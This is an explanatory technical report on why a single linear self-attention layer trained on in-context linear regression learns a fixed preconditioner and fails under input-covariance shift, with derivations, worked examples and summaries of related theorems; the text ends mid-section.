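# Why linear self-attention trained on in-context regression fails when the input covariance changes

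## What is in-context linear regression, and what can change between training and test?

In-context learning means predicting from labelled examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. A large language model does this when someone gives it three product reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and asks about a fourth. In-context linear regression is the same task with lists of numbers instead of text, and labels produced by a hidden linear rule. It is useful for studying in-context learning because the experimenter knows the rule and statisticians have had an exact method for the problem for about two centuries.

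Work in this laboratory has found a weakness in a very small transformer, the type of attention-based network behind most current language models. This one has a single attention layer with its main nonlinearity removed. After training, it can predict labels for linear rules that were not in its training data. But if the inputs are spread out differently from those in training, its predictions are wrong, even though the rule is still linear and least squares still gets every label right.

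### The training game

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) set up the task that most later work uses. Each round of training draws a random task vector w, a list of d numbers hidden from the model, and then inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, which are also lists of d numbers. Each input x_i has the label y_i = w·x_i, which is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w and x_i. A final input, the query x_q, has no label. The prompt consists of the labelled examples and the query, and the model has to predict w·x_q. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error, and the next round draws a new w.

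Garg and colleagues used d = 20 and a network of about 9.5 million parameters, built like OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They trained it for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or 32 million prompts in total. Each prompt has its own w, so memorising task vectors doesn't help. The weights can instead store a procedure for getting from examples to a prediction, and the trained network's predictions came close to those of ordinary least squares. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that least squares is itself an in-context learner by this definition, since it takes in a set of examples and returns a prediction. The transformer is unusual in that it learned its procedure through training.

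Zhang and colleagues study a slightly more general setting, and the rest of this report uses their notation. They draw w from N(0, I_d), so its d entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. They draw the inputs from N(0, Λ), where the covariance matrix Λ determines how the inputs spread. A training prompt has N labelled examples and a test prompt has M, which may differ from N. L is the number of layers, or of passes through one repeated layer; for now L = 1. Training minimises the population loss, which is the expected squared error over infinitely many training prompts, so a shortage of training prompts can't explain the trained layer's errors.

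### One prompt by hand

Take d = 2 and a prompt with two examples. The input (1, 0) has label 2, the input (1, 1) has label 1, and the query is (3, 2).

The first example implies that the first entry of w is 2. The second implies that the entries add up to 1, so the second entry is −1. This gives w = (2, −1), and the query's label is 3·2 + 2·(−1) = 4.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) gets there by a recipe that works for any number of examples. It looks for the linear fit with the smallest squared error on the prompt, and it needs just two averages over the examples:

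S = (1/M) Σ x_i x_iᵀ  and  b = (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

Here x_i x_iᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of pairwise products of the entries of x_i. The OLS estimate of w is S⁻¹b. In the small prompt, S has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and b = (1.5, 0.5). S⁻¹ then has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4), so the estimate is (2, −1), as before.

With only the first example, the second entry of w could be anything, and so could the query's label. In general, OLS needs d examples with linearly independent inputs to determine a unique w.

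### Covariance, eigenvalues and condition number

The matrix S is the prompt's sample covariance, computed without subtracting the mean because the inputs have mean zero by design. The population covariance, Λ, is the covariance of the distribution the inputs come from. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. As the number of examples grows, S converges to Λ.

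Thousands of draws from N(0, Λ) in two dimensions form a round or oval cloud centred on the origin. The oval's long and short axes point along the eigenvectors of Λ, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. The oval's widths are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so eigenvalues of 4 and 1 make a cloud twice as long as it is wide. The same relationships hold in 20 dimensions, where the oval becomes an ellipsoid with 20 axes.

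The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A round cloud has κ = 1, and a cigar-shaped one has a large κ. For the hand-worked prompt, the eigenvalues of S are about 1.31 and 0.19, so κ is about 6.9. κ matters because inverting a matrix means dividing by its eigenvalues. The eigenvalue along the thin direction of the cloud is small, so dividing by it magnifies any error in that direction.

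κ describes shape alone, though. Double every input and each eigenvalue goes up fourfold while κ stays where it was. Turn the cloud by 45 degrees and κ stays put again, although Λ is now a different matrix. So "the covariance changed" can mean a change of size, of shape or of direction, and κ registers only one of these.

### From softmax attention to linear self-attention

Attention lets one position in a transformer's input draw on the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) gave the standard form. Each position yields three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. (This query is different from the prompt's query x_q.) To update a position, the layer takes the inner product of its query with every key and divides by the square root of the keys' dimension to get a score for each key. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides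 by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. In self-attention, all three sets of vectors come from the same input.

To feed a regression prompt into such a layer, Zhang and colleagues stack it into a matrix E. Each labelled example becomes a column with x_i on top and y_i underneath. The last column holds x_q with a 0 in the place of the missing label. For the hand-worked prompt:

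```
        example 1   example 2   query
E  =        1           1         3
            0           1         2
            2           1         0     (labels)
```

In general, E has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. Zhang and colleagues note that arranging the prompt differently would change how the layer learns.

Linear self-attention is attention with the softmax removed, so that each score is a plain inner product of key and query. Zhang and colleagues also merge the key and query weights into one matrix, W_KQ, and the value and output weights into another, W_PV. The whole layer is then

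f(E) = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N

The bracket on the right holds a score for every pair of columns. Multiplying by W_PV E sums the values, weighted by those scores, and dividing by N (M in a test prompt) turns the sum into an average. The E at the front is the usual residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output. The prediction is the bottom-right entry of f(E), where the prompt had its 0.

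In the simplest version of linear self-attention, W_KQ compares only the input parts of two columns, by an ordinary inner product, and W_PV passes on only the labels. In the small prompt, the query (3, 2) has an inner product of 3 with the first example, 5 with the second, and 13 with itself. The 13 adds nothing to the prediction because the query's label slot holds 0. The prediction is therefore (2·3 + 1·5)/2 = 5.5, but the correct answer is 4.

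A softmax layer with the same weights would do worse here because an average of the labels 2, 1 and 0 can't exceed 2, though larger output weights could scale it up. The linear layer can output values above 2, but it goes wrong because it weights each label by how well its example aligns with the query, without correcting for the two examples pointing partly in the same direction. OLS corrects for this by multiplying by S⁻¹.

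The learned weights can supply a correction of their own. Only the last row of W_PV and the first d columns of W_KQ affect the prediction at all. Under the starting conditions that Zhang and colleagues assume, several of those entries begin at zero and stay there, which leaves a prediction of the form

ŷ = x_qᵀ A b

where b is the same average of label times input as in the OLS recipe, and A is a d-by-d matrix built from the weights. A is called the preconditioner, a term from optimisation. Suppose someone tries to fit the prompt's examples by gradient descent, starting from the guess w = 0. The first step moves the guess in the direction b, and A stretches and turns that step before the layer applies it to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, had already found weights that make one linear self-attention layer reproduce one gradient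 step.

The OLS prediction is x_qᵀ S⁻¹ b, so a layer with A = S⁻¹ would answer the hand-worked prompt with exactly 4. But S changes from prompt to prompt, while A is part of the weights and stays fixed once training ends. This mismatch could be why the layer fails when the input covariance changes.

### Task shift, query shift and covariate shift

Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on prompts that differed from the training prompts in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues sorted these differences into categories.

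In a task shift, the distribution of the labelling function changes between training and test while the input distribution stays the same. For example, test prompts might use task vectors three times as long as a typical one in training. Adding random noise to the labels also counts as a task shift.

In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution from the labelled inputs in the same prompt. For example, the labelled inputs might follow the training distribution while the query is ten times longer than any of them. In one test, Garg and colleagues placed the labelled inputs in one orthant, a region where every coordinate keeps a fixed sign, and the query in another. This test mixes two shifts, because inputs confined to one orthant no longer follow the training distribution.

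A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs (covariates) between training and test. The shift that matters here is mostly a change in covariance, from Λ in training to Λ′ at test. For example, doubling every input gives Λ′ = 4Λ. Garg and colleagues tested a skewed covariance, which stretches a round cloud of inputs along some directions and flattens it along others. In all these cases, the rule y = w·x stays the same.

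### Why least squares is the yardstick

OLS still predicts correctly under all of these shifts, provided the labels are exactly linear and the prompt has at least d linearly independent inputs. Substituting y_i = w·x_i into the definition of b gives b = Sw, so S⁻¹b = S⁻¹Sw = w. This holds for any w, which covers every task shift that keeps the labels linear, and for any input distribution, which covers covariate shift. Because OLS recovers w exactly, it also gives the right label for any query.

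For example, multiplying both inputs in the small prompt by ten gives (10, 0) and (10, 10), with labels 20 and 10, and w = (2, −1) still solves both equations.

So when a model fails on noiseless prompts of this kind, its procedure is at fault, because the prompt contained all the information needed. Most machine learning tests don't identify the cause of failure this clearly. But the diagnosis depends on the labels being noiseless. With noisy labels, OLS is no longer exact, and a covariance with a large κ increases its error because S⁻¹ magnifies noise along directions in which the inputs vary little.

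The baseline at the other end of the scale is the zero predictor, which always answers 0. With w drawn from N(0, I_d), its expected squared error equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the input covariance, which is 20 for 20-dimensional inputs with identity covariance. A model with a larger error than this is less accurate than one that ignores its input and answers 0.

### Why study so small a model

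Researchers study a single linear self-attention layer, though it is much simpler than a language model, because its trained solution can be written down exactly. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), Bai and Huang simplify the layer further by fixing the value weights and leaving one trainable matrix. The prediction is then linear in that matrix and the training loss is quadratic, so they can give a formula for the weights at every moment of training, even when the number of training prompts is finite. Zhang and colleagues train both matrices. Their loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck, but they prove that it reaches a global minimum, which they identify.

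It is uncertain how much the small model tells us about large ones. Merging the weight matrices looks fairly harmless, since Zhang and colleagues cite trained vision transformers in which both merged products are close to multiples of the identity matrix. To justify leaving out the softmax, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on earlier experiments in which linear attention, trained on regression, behaved much like standard transformers. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that linear-attention mechanisms are spreading in real-world models, so the simplified layer is closer to what is used in practice than it used to be. The same paper also finds that when the labels follow a curved function of w·x, the layer learns only the linear part of the curve and the rest acts as noise, however much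 training data there is.

The simplification gives an exact formula for A in terms of the training covariance Λ, so we can derive the effect of testing on Λ′ algebraically instead of guessing what a network with millions of weights might be doing.

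## What does one linear attention layer learn from prompts that share a covariance?

If every training prompt draws its inputs from the same distribution N(0, Λ), a single linear self-attention layer learns one fixed preconditioner, A = Γ⁻¹, where Γ is the training covariance Λ plus two corrections that shrink toward zero as training prompts get longer. The formula takes a few lines of algebra to derive, but proving that training converges to this solution is harder because the loss surface has a point where gradient descent can stall.

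### One gradient step from zero

Zhang and colleagues write the layer's prediction as a product: the last row of W_PV, times the matrix EEᵀ/N, times the first d columns of W_KQ, times x_q. Everything the layer takes from the labelled examples is in the middle matrix, which has four blocks:

```
            S + x_q x_qᵀ/N      b
EEᵀ/N  =
            bᵀ                  average of y_i²
```

Suppose the last row of W_PV is zero except for its final entry, u₋₁, and the first d columns of W_KQ are a d-by-d block U₁₁ above a row of zeros. Then only the bottom-left of the four blocks, bᵀ, affects the prediction. The prediction is u₋₁ bᵀ U₁₁ x_q, or equivalently x_qᵀ A b with A = u₋₁ U₁₁ᵀ.

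This is the preconditioned gradient step described earlier. For a guess v, the squared error (1/2N) Σ (v·x_i − y_i)² has gradient Sv − b, which equals −b at v = 0, so one step from zero, preconditioned by A, gives v = Ab. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, where each extra layer of this form adds one more step.

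The sample covariance S multiplies v in the gradient, so it drops out when v = 0. A single step from zero therefore depends on the prompt only through b.

If A is the identity, the layer takes a plain gradient step. With noiseless labels, b = Sw, and in a long prompt S is close to Λ, so the layer predicts roughly x_qᵀΛw. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is wrong unless Λ is also the identity. A therefore has to cancel Λ without depending on the prompt.

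### Deriving the best preconditioner

With d = 1 the calculation fits in a paragraph. Λ is a single variance λ, S is a single number s, and b = sw. The layer predicts a·s·w·x_q and the right answer is w·x_q, so a·s should be close to 1. But s varies from prompt to prompt while a stays the same. The expected squared error is proportional to

E[(as − 1)²] = a² E[s²] − 2a E[s] + 1

which is smallest at a = E[s]/E[s²]. For Gaussian inputs E[s] = λ and E[s²] = λ²(1 + 2/N), because s has variance 2λ²/N. The best a is 1/(λ(1 + 2/N)), a little less than the inverse variance.

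The same steps work with matrices. The error on one prompt is x_qᵀ(AS − I)w. Squaring it and averaging over w ~ N(0, I) and x_q ~ N(0, Λ) gives

error(A) = tr(Λ A E[S²] Aᵀ) − 2 tr(Λ A Λ) + tr Λ

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is a quadratic bowl in A, with one lowest point. Setting the derivative to zero gives A E[S²] = Λ.

The remaining expectation is E[S²], the second moment of the sample covariance. Multiplying out S² gives N² terms of the form x_i x_iᵀ x_j x_jᵀ, each divided by N².

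- In N(N − 1) of them i and j are different examples. The two factors are independent, so the average is Λ².
- In the other N terms i = j, and the average is E[‖x‖² x xᵀ]. For a Gaussian this equals 2Λ² + tr(Λ)Λ. The 2 comes from the fact that a Gaussian coordinate with variance λ has fourth moment 3λ² instead of λ².

Adding these up:

E[S²] = (1 + 1/N) Λ² + (tr Λ/N) Λ = ΓΛ,  with  Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

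The condition A E[S²] = Λ becomes AΓΛ = Λ, and so A = Γ⁻¹.

### What each term of Γ does

If every prompt's sample covariance matched the population covariance exactly, A would be the inverse of the leading term, Λ. The Λ/N term shrinks the step slightly, by the same proportion in every direction.

The trace term has a larger effect. It adds tr Λ/N to every eigenvalue, so it matters most in directions where the inputs vary little. A label y = w·x has variance tr Λ when w is drawn from N(0, I), so the term is the variance of a label divided by the number of examples. The layer estimates the first entry of w by averaging y_i times the first entry of x_i. The other entries of w also contribute to y_i, and they act as noise in this estimate. Actual label noise has the same effect. If each label has independent noise of variance σ², the calculation above gives (tr Λ + σ²)/N instead of tr Λ/N.

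Ahn and colleagues describe the trace term as a regulariser that grows when examples are few and inputs have high variance. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks its estimate, adds a similar constant to the sample covariance before inverting it. Unlike the attention layer, ridge regression inverts the covariance of the current prompt.

For two-dimensional inputs with variances 4 and 1, the preconditioner is diagonal, with these entries:

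| Training prompt length N | Wide direction (variance 4) | Thin direction (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.244 | 0.943 |
| 1,000 | 0.249 | 0.994 |
| Limit, Λ⁻¹ | 0.250 | 1.000 |

At N = 10 the layer recovers, on average, 82% of w's entry along the wide direction and 63% of its entry along the thin one. Both approach 100% as N grows, because the two corrections are divided by N, so Γ tends to Λ. To get close to 100% in every direction, N must be large compared with tr Λ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. That ratio is d for a round cloud and can be much larger for a stretched one.

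The shrinkage can be heavy at ordinary prompt lengths. With 20-dimensional inputs, identity covariance and N = 40, the formula gives A = 0.66·I. The optimal layer's expected squared error is then about 6.9, compared with 20 for the zero predictor and 0 for OLS.

### Does training actually get there?

The error is a convex function of A, but training adjusts u₋₁ and U₁₁, whose product is A. The error is not convex in those two variables.

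When d = 1, as before, u₋₁ and U₁₁ are single numbers and Γ is a number γ. The loss depends only on the product u₋₁U₁₁ and is smallest when the product equals 1/γ. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the product unchanged, so it turns one minimum into another. Halfway between these two minima, both weights are zero and the layer always outputs 0. The loss is higher there than at either minimum, so it isn't convex. The origin is also a saddle point, where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move.

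Theorem 4.1 of Zhang and colleagues proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, avoids this trap from a suitable starting point. At the start, W_PV is zero except for its bottom-right entry, which is σ. W_KQ is zero except for its top-left block, which is σΘΘᵀ, where Θ is a d-by-d matrix scaled so that the squared entries of ΘΘᵀ sum to 1. Θ can be random, as long as ΘΛ isn't zero. The scale σ must satisfy σ²·‖Γ‖·√d < 2, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. In the 20-dimensional example above, this allows any σ below about 0.54.

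Under these conditions, gradient flow on the population loss converges to a global minimum, with

u₋₁ → ‖Γ⁻¹‖^(1/2)  and  U₁₁ → Γ⁻¹ / ‖Γ⁻¹‖^(1/2)

Here ‖Γ⁻¹‖ is the Frobenius norm. The product of the two limits is Γ⁻¹, the preconditioner that the algebra gave.

### How the proof works

Zhang and colleagues first collect the weights that affect the prediction into one vector u. The prediction is then a quadratic form uᵀHu, where the matrix H depends only on the prompt. H has negative eigenvalues, which generalizes the problem seen with d = 1. The loss is the square of a quadratic, so it is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights.

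The weights that start at zero stay there because the forces on them all contain an odd power of w, and since w and −w are equally likely, those forces average out. What is left is a system of d² + 1 coupled equations, or 401 of them when d = 20:

dU₁₁/dt = −u₋₁² Γ Λ U₁₁ Λ + u₋₁ Λ²

du₋₁/dt = −tr(u₋₁ Γ Λ U₁₁ Λ U₁₁ᵀ − Λ² U₁₁ᵀ)

The first equation also gives the order in which the layer learns. Early on, when the weights are small, the u₋₁Λ² term dominates, and along an eigenvector of Λ it is proportional to the square of the eigenvalue. If two directions have variances 4 and 1, the weight for the first starts growing 16 times as fast as the weight for the second. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes a closely related case, with separate query and key matrices that both start as small multiples of the identity. In that case, the eigenvectors stay fixed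 throughout training, and the layer learns only how much to scale each direction.

Completing the square shows where the flow can come to rest. The gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss equals

½ ‖ Γ^(1/2) (u₋₁ Λ^(1/2) U₁₁ Λ^(1/2) − ΛΓ⁻¹) ‖²

and it is zero only when u₋₁U₁₁ = Γ⁻¹. So the minima are exactly the pairs with the right product. The remaining danger is the saddle at the origin.

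The special initialisation solves this problem. Multiplying the first equation by U₁₁ᵀ and the second by u₋₁ shows that u₋₁² and the squared Frobenius norm of U₁₁ change at the same rate. Both start at σ², so they stay equal. This is the "balanced" condition, and it means that neither factor can shrink to zero while the other stays large. The bound on σ ensures that the layer starts with a lower loss than the zero predictor. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so u₋₁ can't reach zero, because that would turn the layer into the zero predictor. Together with the balance condition, this argument gives a positive lower bound on u₋₁ throughout training.

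Once u₋₁ is safely above zero, the gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its minimum. Formally, the loss satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, meaning that the squared gradient norm is at least a constant μ times the gap between the loss and its minimum. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). This guaranteed rate is slow when σ is small or Λ has very small eigenvalues. For small σ, μ is roughly proportional to σ², since training starts near the saddle and takes a long time to leave it.

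### What the theorem assumes

Some of the assumptions matter more than others.

The formula for A uses the Gaussian assumption only to compute the fourth moments in E[S²]. For other input distributions with mean zero, the best preconditioner of this form is still Λ(E[S²])⁻¹. For example, if inputs have ten independent coordinates, each uniform between −1 and 1, and each prompt has ten examples, the best A is 1.52 times the identity. For Gaussian inputs with the same variance, it is 1.43 times the identity, while the inverse covariance is 3 times the identity. In this example, the short prompts affect A much more than the change in distribution does.

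The form of the best A depends on the distribution of w. If w comes from N(0, Λ⁻¹) instead of N(0, I), every direction contributes equally to the labels, and the correction no longer favours high-variance directions over low-variance ones. The best A is then an exact multiple of Λ⁻¹ for every N.

The population loss assumes infinitely many training prompts. Bai and Huang analyze a finite number P of prompts and add a weight-decay penalty, which discourages large weights. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) measures the amount of data as P/d², where d is the input dimension. In its experiments with plentiful data, a layer with merged key and query weights and one with separate weights learned a similar diagonal structure, which is optimal. When the ratio was below 1, the layer with separate weights had lower error on new prompts. For d = 20, a ratio of 1 means only 400 prompts,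 so the difference matters mainly when prompts are scarce.

*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work showing that merged and separate key and query weights can follow markedly different paths during training. So the differential equations above describe the merged layer and aren't a general account of how attention learns, even where the endpoint is the same.

The initialisation is the most restrictive assumption. It sets blocks of the weights to zero and matches the sizes of the two remaining pieces, which ordinary training code doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues don't settle whether the result holds for more general initialisations or for stochastic gradient descent with finite steps. The evidence that it holds in practice is experimental.

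### Three other results on the same layer

That evidence predates the theorem. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to train a layer from small initial weights on freshly drawn prompts, each with ten examples whose inputs had ten uniformly distributed coordinates. They compared the trained layer with one they had built by hand to take a single gradient descent step. They chose the step size by a search over 10,000 tasks.

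On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their weights also matched after the researchers corrected for a scaling that doesn't affect the output (doubling one factor and halving the other leaves A unchanged). Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. These results are good evidence that ordinary training finds the gradient step, but the paper doesn't prove that training must find it or that no other weights would do better. Because the paper's inputs had equal variance in every direction, a plain gradient step with a well-chosen size was enough.

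Ahn and colleagues proved that the weights with A = Γ⁻¹ are a global minimum of the population loss over all settings of the layer's weights, including the weights that the derivation above fixed at zero. A layer that also uses the other blocks of EEᵀ/N therefore cannot achieve a lower loss.

Ahn and colleagues split the loss into d pieces, one for each coordinate of the query. Each piece is a convex function of a matrix formed from products of the weights, so any point where its gradient is zero is a minimum. They show that a single choice of weights minimises all d pieces at once, but this doesn't establish that training reaches those weights. They also studied attention with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, in place of softmax. For inputs with identity covariance, and with one row of the weights fixed at zero, the best weights have the same form as in the linear case. For long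 prompts the multiplier is about twice as large, which makes sense because ReLU removes roughly half of the scores.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, add noise to the labels and prove a slightly stronger result for inputs with identity covariance: every global minimum, whatever its weights, makes the same predictions as one gradient step. They also prove the exact Λ⁻¹ result for w drawn from N(0, Λ⁻¹).

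Another theorem in the same paper covers nonlinear training labels, such as those from a randomly drawn neural network. If neither rotating the inputs nor flipping the sign of the labels changes the distribution of functions, the best layer still takes one plain gradient step, and only the step size can change. The algorithm this layer learns therefore depends much more on the input distribution than on the labelling rule.

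The three 2023 results, by Ahn et al., Zhang et al. and Mahankali et al., appeared within weeks of each other. Only Zhang et al. prove that training converges.

### The inverse covariance is in the weights

Mahankali and colleagues also explain why the layer learns a gradient step rather than ridge regression, which is the best possible predictor when labels are noisy. Their first lemma shows that minimising the loss amounts to bringing the layer's implied task vector as close as possible to the ridge estimate. But ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs. The layer can't do this because its output is at most quadratic in the example inputs, and matrix inversion is a much more complicated function of them. It can't compute OLS for the same reason.

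So the layer applies the same matrix Γ⁻¹ to every prompt rather than computing an inverse from the prompt. Training fixes this matrix, which is close to Λ⁻¹ when training prompts are long. With noiseless labels, the layer's prediction is x_qᵀΓ⁻¹Sw, which is accurate when Γ⁻¹S is close to the identity. A new task vector w doesn't affect Γ⁻¹S, but test inputs with a different covariance Λ′ change S while Γ⁻¹ stays fixed.

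The hand-worked prompt from earlier had b = (1.5, 0.5), the query (3, 2) and the correct label 4. A layer trained on ten-example prompts with identity covariance has A = 0.77·I and predicts 4.23. A layer trained on ten-example prompts with variances 4 and 1 has the preconditioner in the first row of the table and predicts 1.54 for the same prompt.

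## Why does a new task vector do little harm?

With noiseless labels, the layer's prediction x_qᵀΓ⁻¹Sw depends on the task vector only through its last factor. As the test prompt gets longer, S tends to Λ, and the prediction tends to

x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ Λ w

When training prompts are long, Γ is close to Λ, so the prediction is close to w·x_q, the right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this calculation holds for any w, not just vectors likely to appear in training.

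The length of w does not affect the relative error. If w becomes a thousand times longer, every label, the average b, the prediction and the right answer become a thousand times larger.

### How close is close?

In the earlier example with Λ = I, d = 20 and N = 40, A was 0.656 times the identity, so on a very long test prompt the layer outputs about 0.656 w·x_q. If the correct label is 10, it outputs about 6.56. The relative squared error (the error as a fraction of the zero predictor's) is (1 − 0.656)², or about 0.12, for every w.

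More test examples can't remove this error, because Γ⁻¹ is fixed. For Λ = I, the shortfall is (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) = 21/61 ≈ 0.344. Reducing the relative squared error to 1% would take training prompts of 189 examples.

The shrinkage reduces error at the training length. A layer with A = I has no systematic shortfall, but its relative error on 40-example prompts is 0.53, compared with 0.34 for the trained layer.

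When Λ is stretched, the error on a new task vector w depends on its direction. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 1 and N = 10, the relative error on long test prompts is 3% if w points along the direction with variance 4 and 14% if it points along the direction with variance 1.

### Theorem 4.2

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers labels that aren't linear in the inputs. Suppose the test inputs follow N(0, Λ), as in training, and the pairs (x, y) come from any joint distribution with certain finite moments. Let w* = Λ⁻¹E[yx], which is the task vector of the best linear predictor for that distribution, and let V be the covariance matrix of the vector yx. The layer's expected squared error is then the sum of three parts:

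- the error of the best linear predictor, E[(w*·x − y)²]
- (1/M) tr(V Γ⁻² Λ)
- (1/N²) w*ᵀ (Λ + tr(Λ) I)² Γ⁻² Λ w*

Zhang and colleagues write the 1/N² part as a sum of three squared norms, combined here into one term. Since Γ − Λ equals (Λ + tr(Λ) I)/N, this term is the expected square of the shortfall computed above, x_qᵀ(I − Γ⁻¹Λ)w*. The shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/N, so its square shrinks as 1/N².

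The 1/M part is the variance from estimating w* with a finite number of examples. In the 20-dimensional example with noiseless linear labels, it is 9.03/M as a fraction of the zero predictor's error. Adding the shortfall gives the relative errors below, with a second column for longer training prompts:

| Test prompt length M | N = 40 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
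| 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Longer training prompts help on long test prompts and hurt on short ones, where the lighter shrinkage lets more of the estimation noise through.

For w drawn from N(0, I), Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler bound on the shortfall part, (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr(Λ)/N². In the example with N = 40, the bound is 5.5 and the exact value is 2.4. The bound is loose because it replaces Γ with the smaller matrix Λ, but it shows that a large κ makes the shortfall worse even when the covariance is the same in training and test.

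### Noisy and nonlinear labels

If each label is w·x plus independent noise of variance σ², then w* is still w, so the shortfall doesn't change. The best linear predictor now has error σ², which no method can avoid. The noise also adds σ² tr(Γ⁻²Λ²)/M to the estimation variance. In the example with N = M = 40 and σ² = 1, that term is 0.2.

When the labels are nonlinear, the layer learns only their linear part. Suppose d = 1, the inputs have variance 1 and y = x³. Then w* = E[x⁴] = 3, so after long training and test prompts the layer predicts about 3x_q. Its squared error is about 6, compared with 15 for the zero predictor. If y = x², E[yx] is zero, and the layer predicts about 0 for every query. The fit must also pass through the origin, so adding a constant to every label adds error that the layer can't remove. OLS without an intercept has the same limitations on long prompts. The theorem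 guarantees performance close to that of the best linear predictor, which may itself be poor.

Full transformers are not exactly linear in w, so they have no such guarantee about length. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, the GPT-2-style model had an error of 0.0006 on 40-example prompts. When Garg and colleagues cut the length of the task vectors to a third or a half, or doubled it, the error stayed between 0.0008 and 0.0016. Tripling the length raised the error to 0.028, which is still small.

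### Changing only the query

The layer's prediction is the inner product of x_q with an estimated task vector, Γ⁻¹b. The layer computes this estimate from the labelled examples, without using the query. If the estimate is close to w, the prediction is close to w·x_q for any query.

In the example with Λ = I and N = 40, the answer on a long test prompt is 0.656 w·x_q for a query of any length. Making a query ten times longer multiplies both its error and its label by ten, so the relative error doesn't change. When Λ has unequal eigenvalues and the training prompts are short, queries along low-variance directions have larger relative errors, because the estimate of w is worse there.

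Query shift does cause failure when the prompt is short and the query is orthogonal to all the prompt's inputs. Suppose the prompt has only the example (1, 0) with label 2, and the query is (0, 3). For a layer trained with Λ = I, Γ⁻¹b is a multiple of (2, 0), so the prediction is 0. If w is (2, −1), the correct label is −3. With fewer than d examples, such queries always exist, and no method could do better on them without prior knowledge of w. The transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* also predicted values close to 0 when the query was orthogonal to the prompt's inputs.

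### What if training has only a few task vectors?

All of this assumes that every training prompt draws a new w from N(0, I), and the best A depends on that distribution.

Let R be the average of wwᵀ over the training task vectors. For w drawn from N(0, I), R is the identity. Repeating the earlier minimisation with Λ = I and a general R gives

A = R ((1 + 1/N) R + (tr R/N) I)⁻¹

Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue r, A multiplies b by r/((1 + 1/N) r + tr R/N). If r is zero, this factor is zero. In training, w never had a component in that direction, so using the labels to estimate one would not have reduced the loss.

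Suppose d = 20 and training reuses the same ten task vectors. R then has rank ten, and the layer discards the other ten directions. A new w from N(0, I) has on average half its squared length in those directions, so the relative error can't fall below about 0.5, however long the prompts are.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, work out what happens when the number of training prompts is also finite. They draw k task vectors once from N(0, I) and assign one at random to each of P training prompts. They fit the weights of a simplified linear attention layer by ridge regression. Their formulas describe the limit in which d grows while N/d, k/d and P/d² stay constant. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with d around 100 match the formulas.

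One test for memorisation is to subtract the layer's error on the k training task vectors from its error on new ones. For long prompts, plentiful data and noiseless labels, the difference tends to 1 − k/d when k is below d, and to zero when k is above d. This agrees with the rank argument, because d task vectors are enough to span every direction. At ordinary prompt lengths the transition at k = d is less abrupt, and for large k the difference falls in proportion to d/k.

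Lu and colleagues compare the attention layer with a predictor that does memorise, the best possible one given the k training vectors and the assumption that the test vector is one of them. This predictor needs a number of training vectors exponential in d to do well on new ones, whereas the attention layer needs only a number proportional to d. The researchers also found a similar transition in a small transformer with softmax attention and MLPs (the fully connected layers between attention layers), at k slightly below d.

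When k is smaller than d, with noisy labels and no regularisation, the error on new tasks grows without limit as prompts get longer. The training prompts contain almost no signal in the directions that the task vectors miss, so the fitted weights there are mostly estimation error. That error affects predictions when a new w has a component in those directions. Lu and colleagues attribute the divergence to the lack of regularisation.

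The number of prompts, P, has a separate effect on error. Without regularisation, error peaks when P is close to d², where the layer has just enough weights to fit every training prompt exactly. Most experiments use far more prompts than that. They also usually have plenty of distinct task vectors. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports that even 10,000 distinct vectors, or 500 per dimension, gave about the same error as a new vector for every prompt.

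### What if the training tasks favour some directions?

Even a large set of task vectors can be spread unevenly across directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to task vectors with covariance C_train in training and C_test at test. The inputs have the same isotropic distribution in both.

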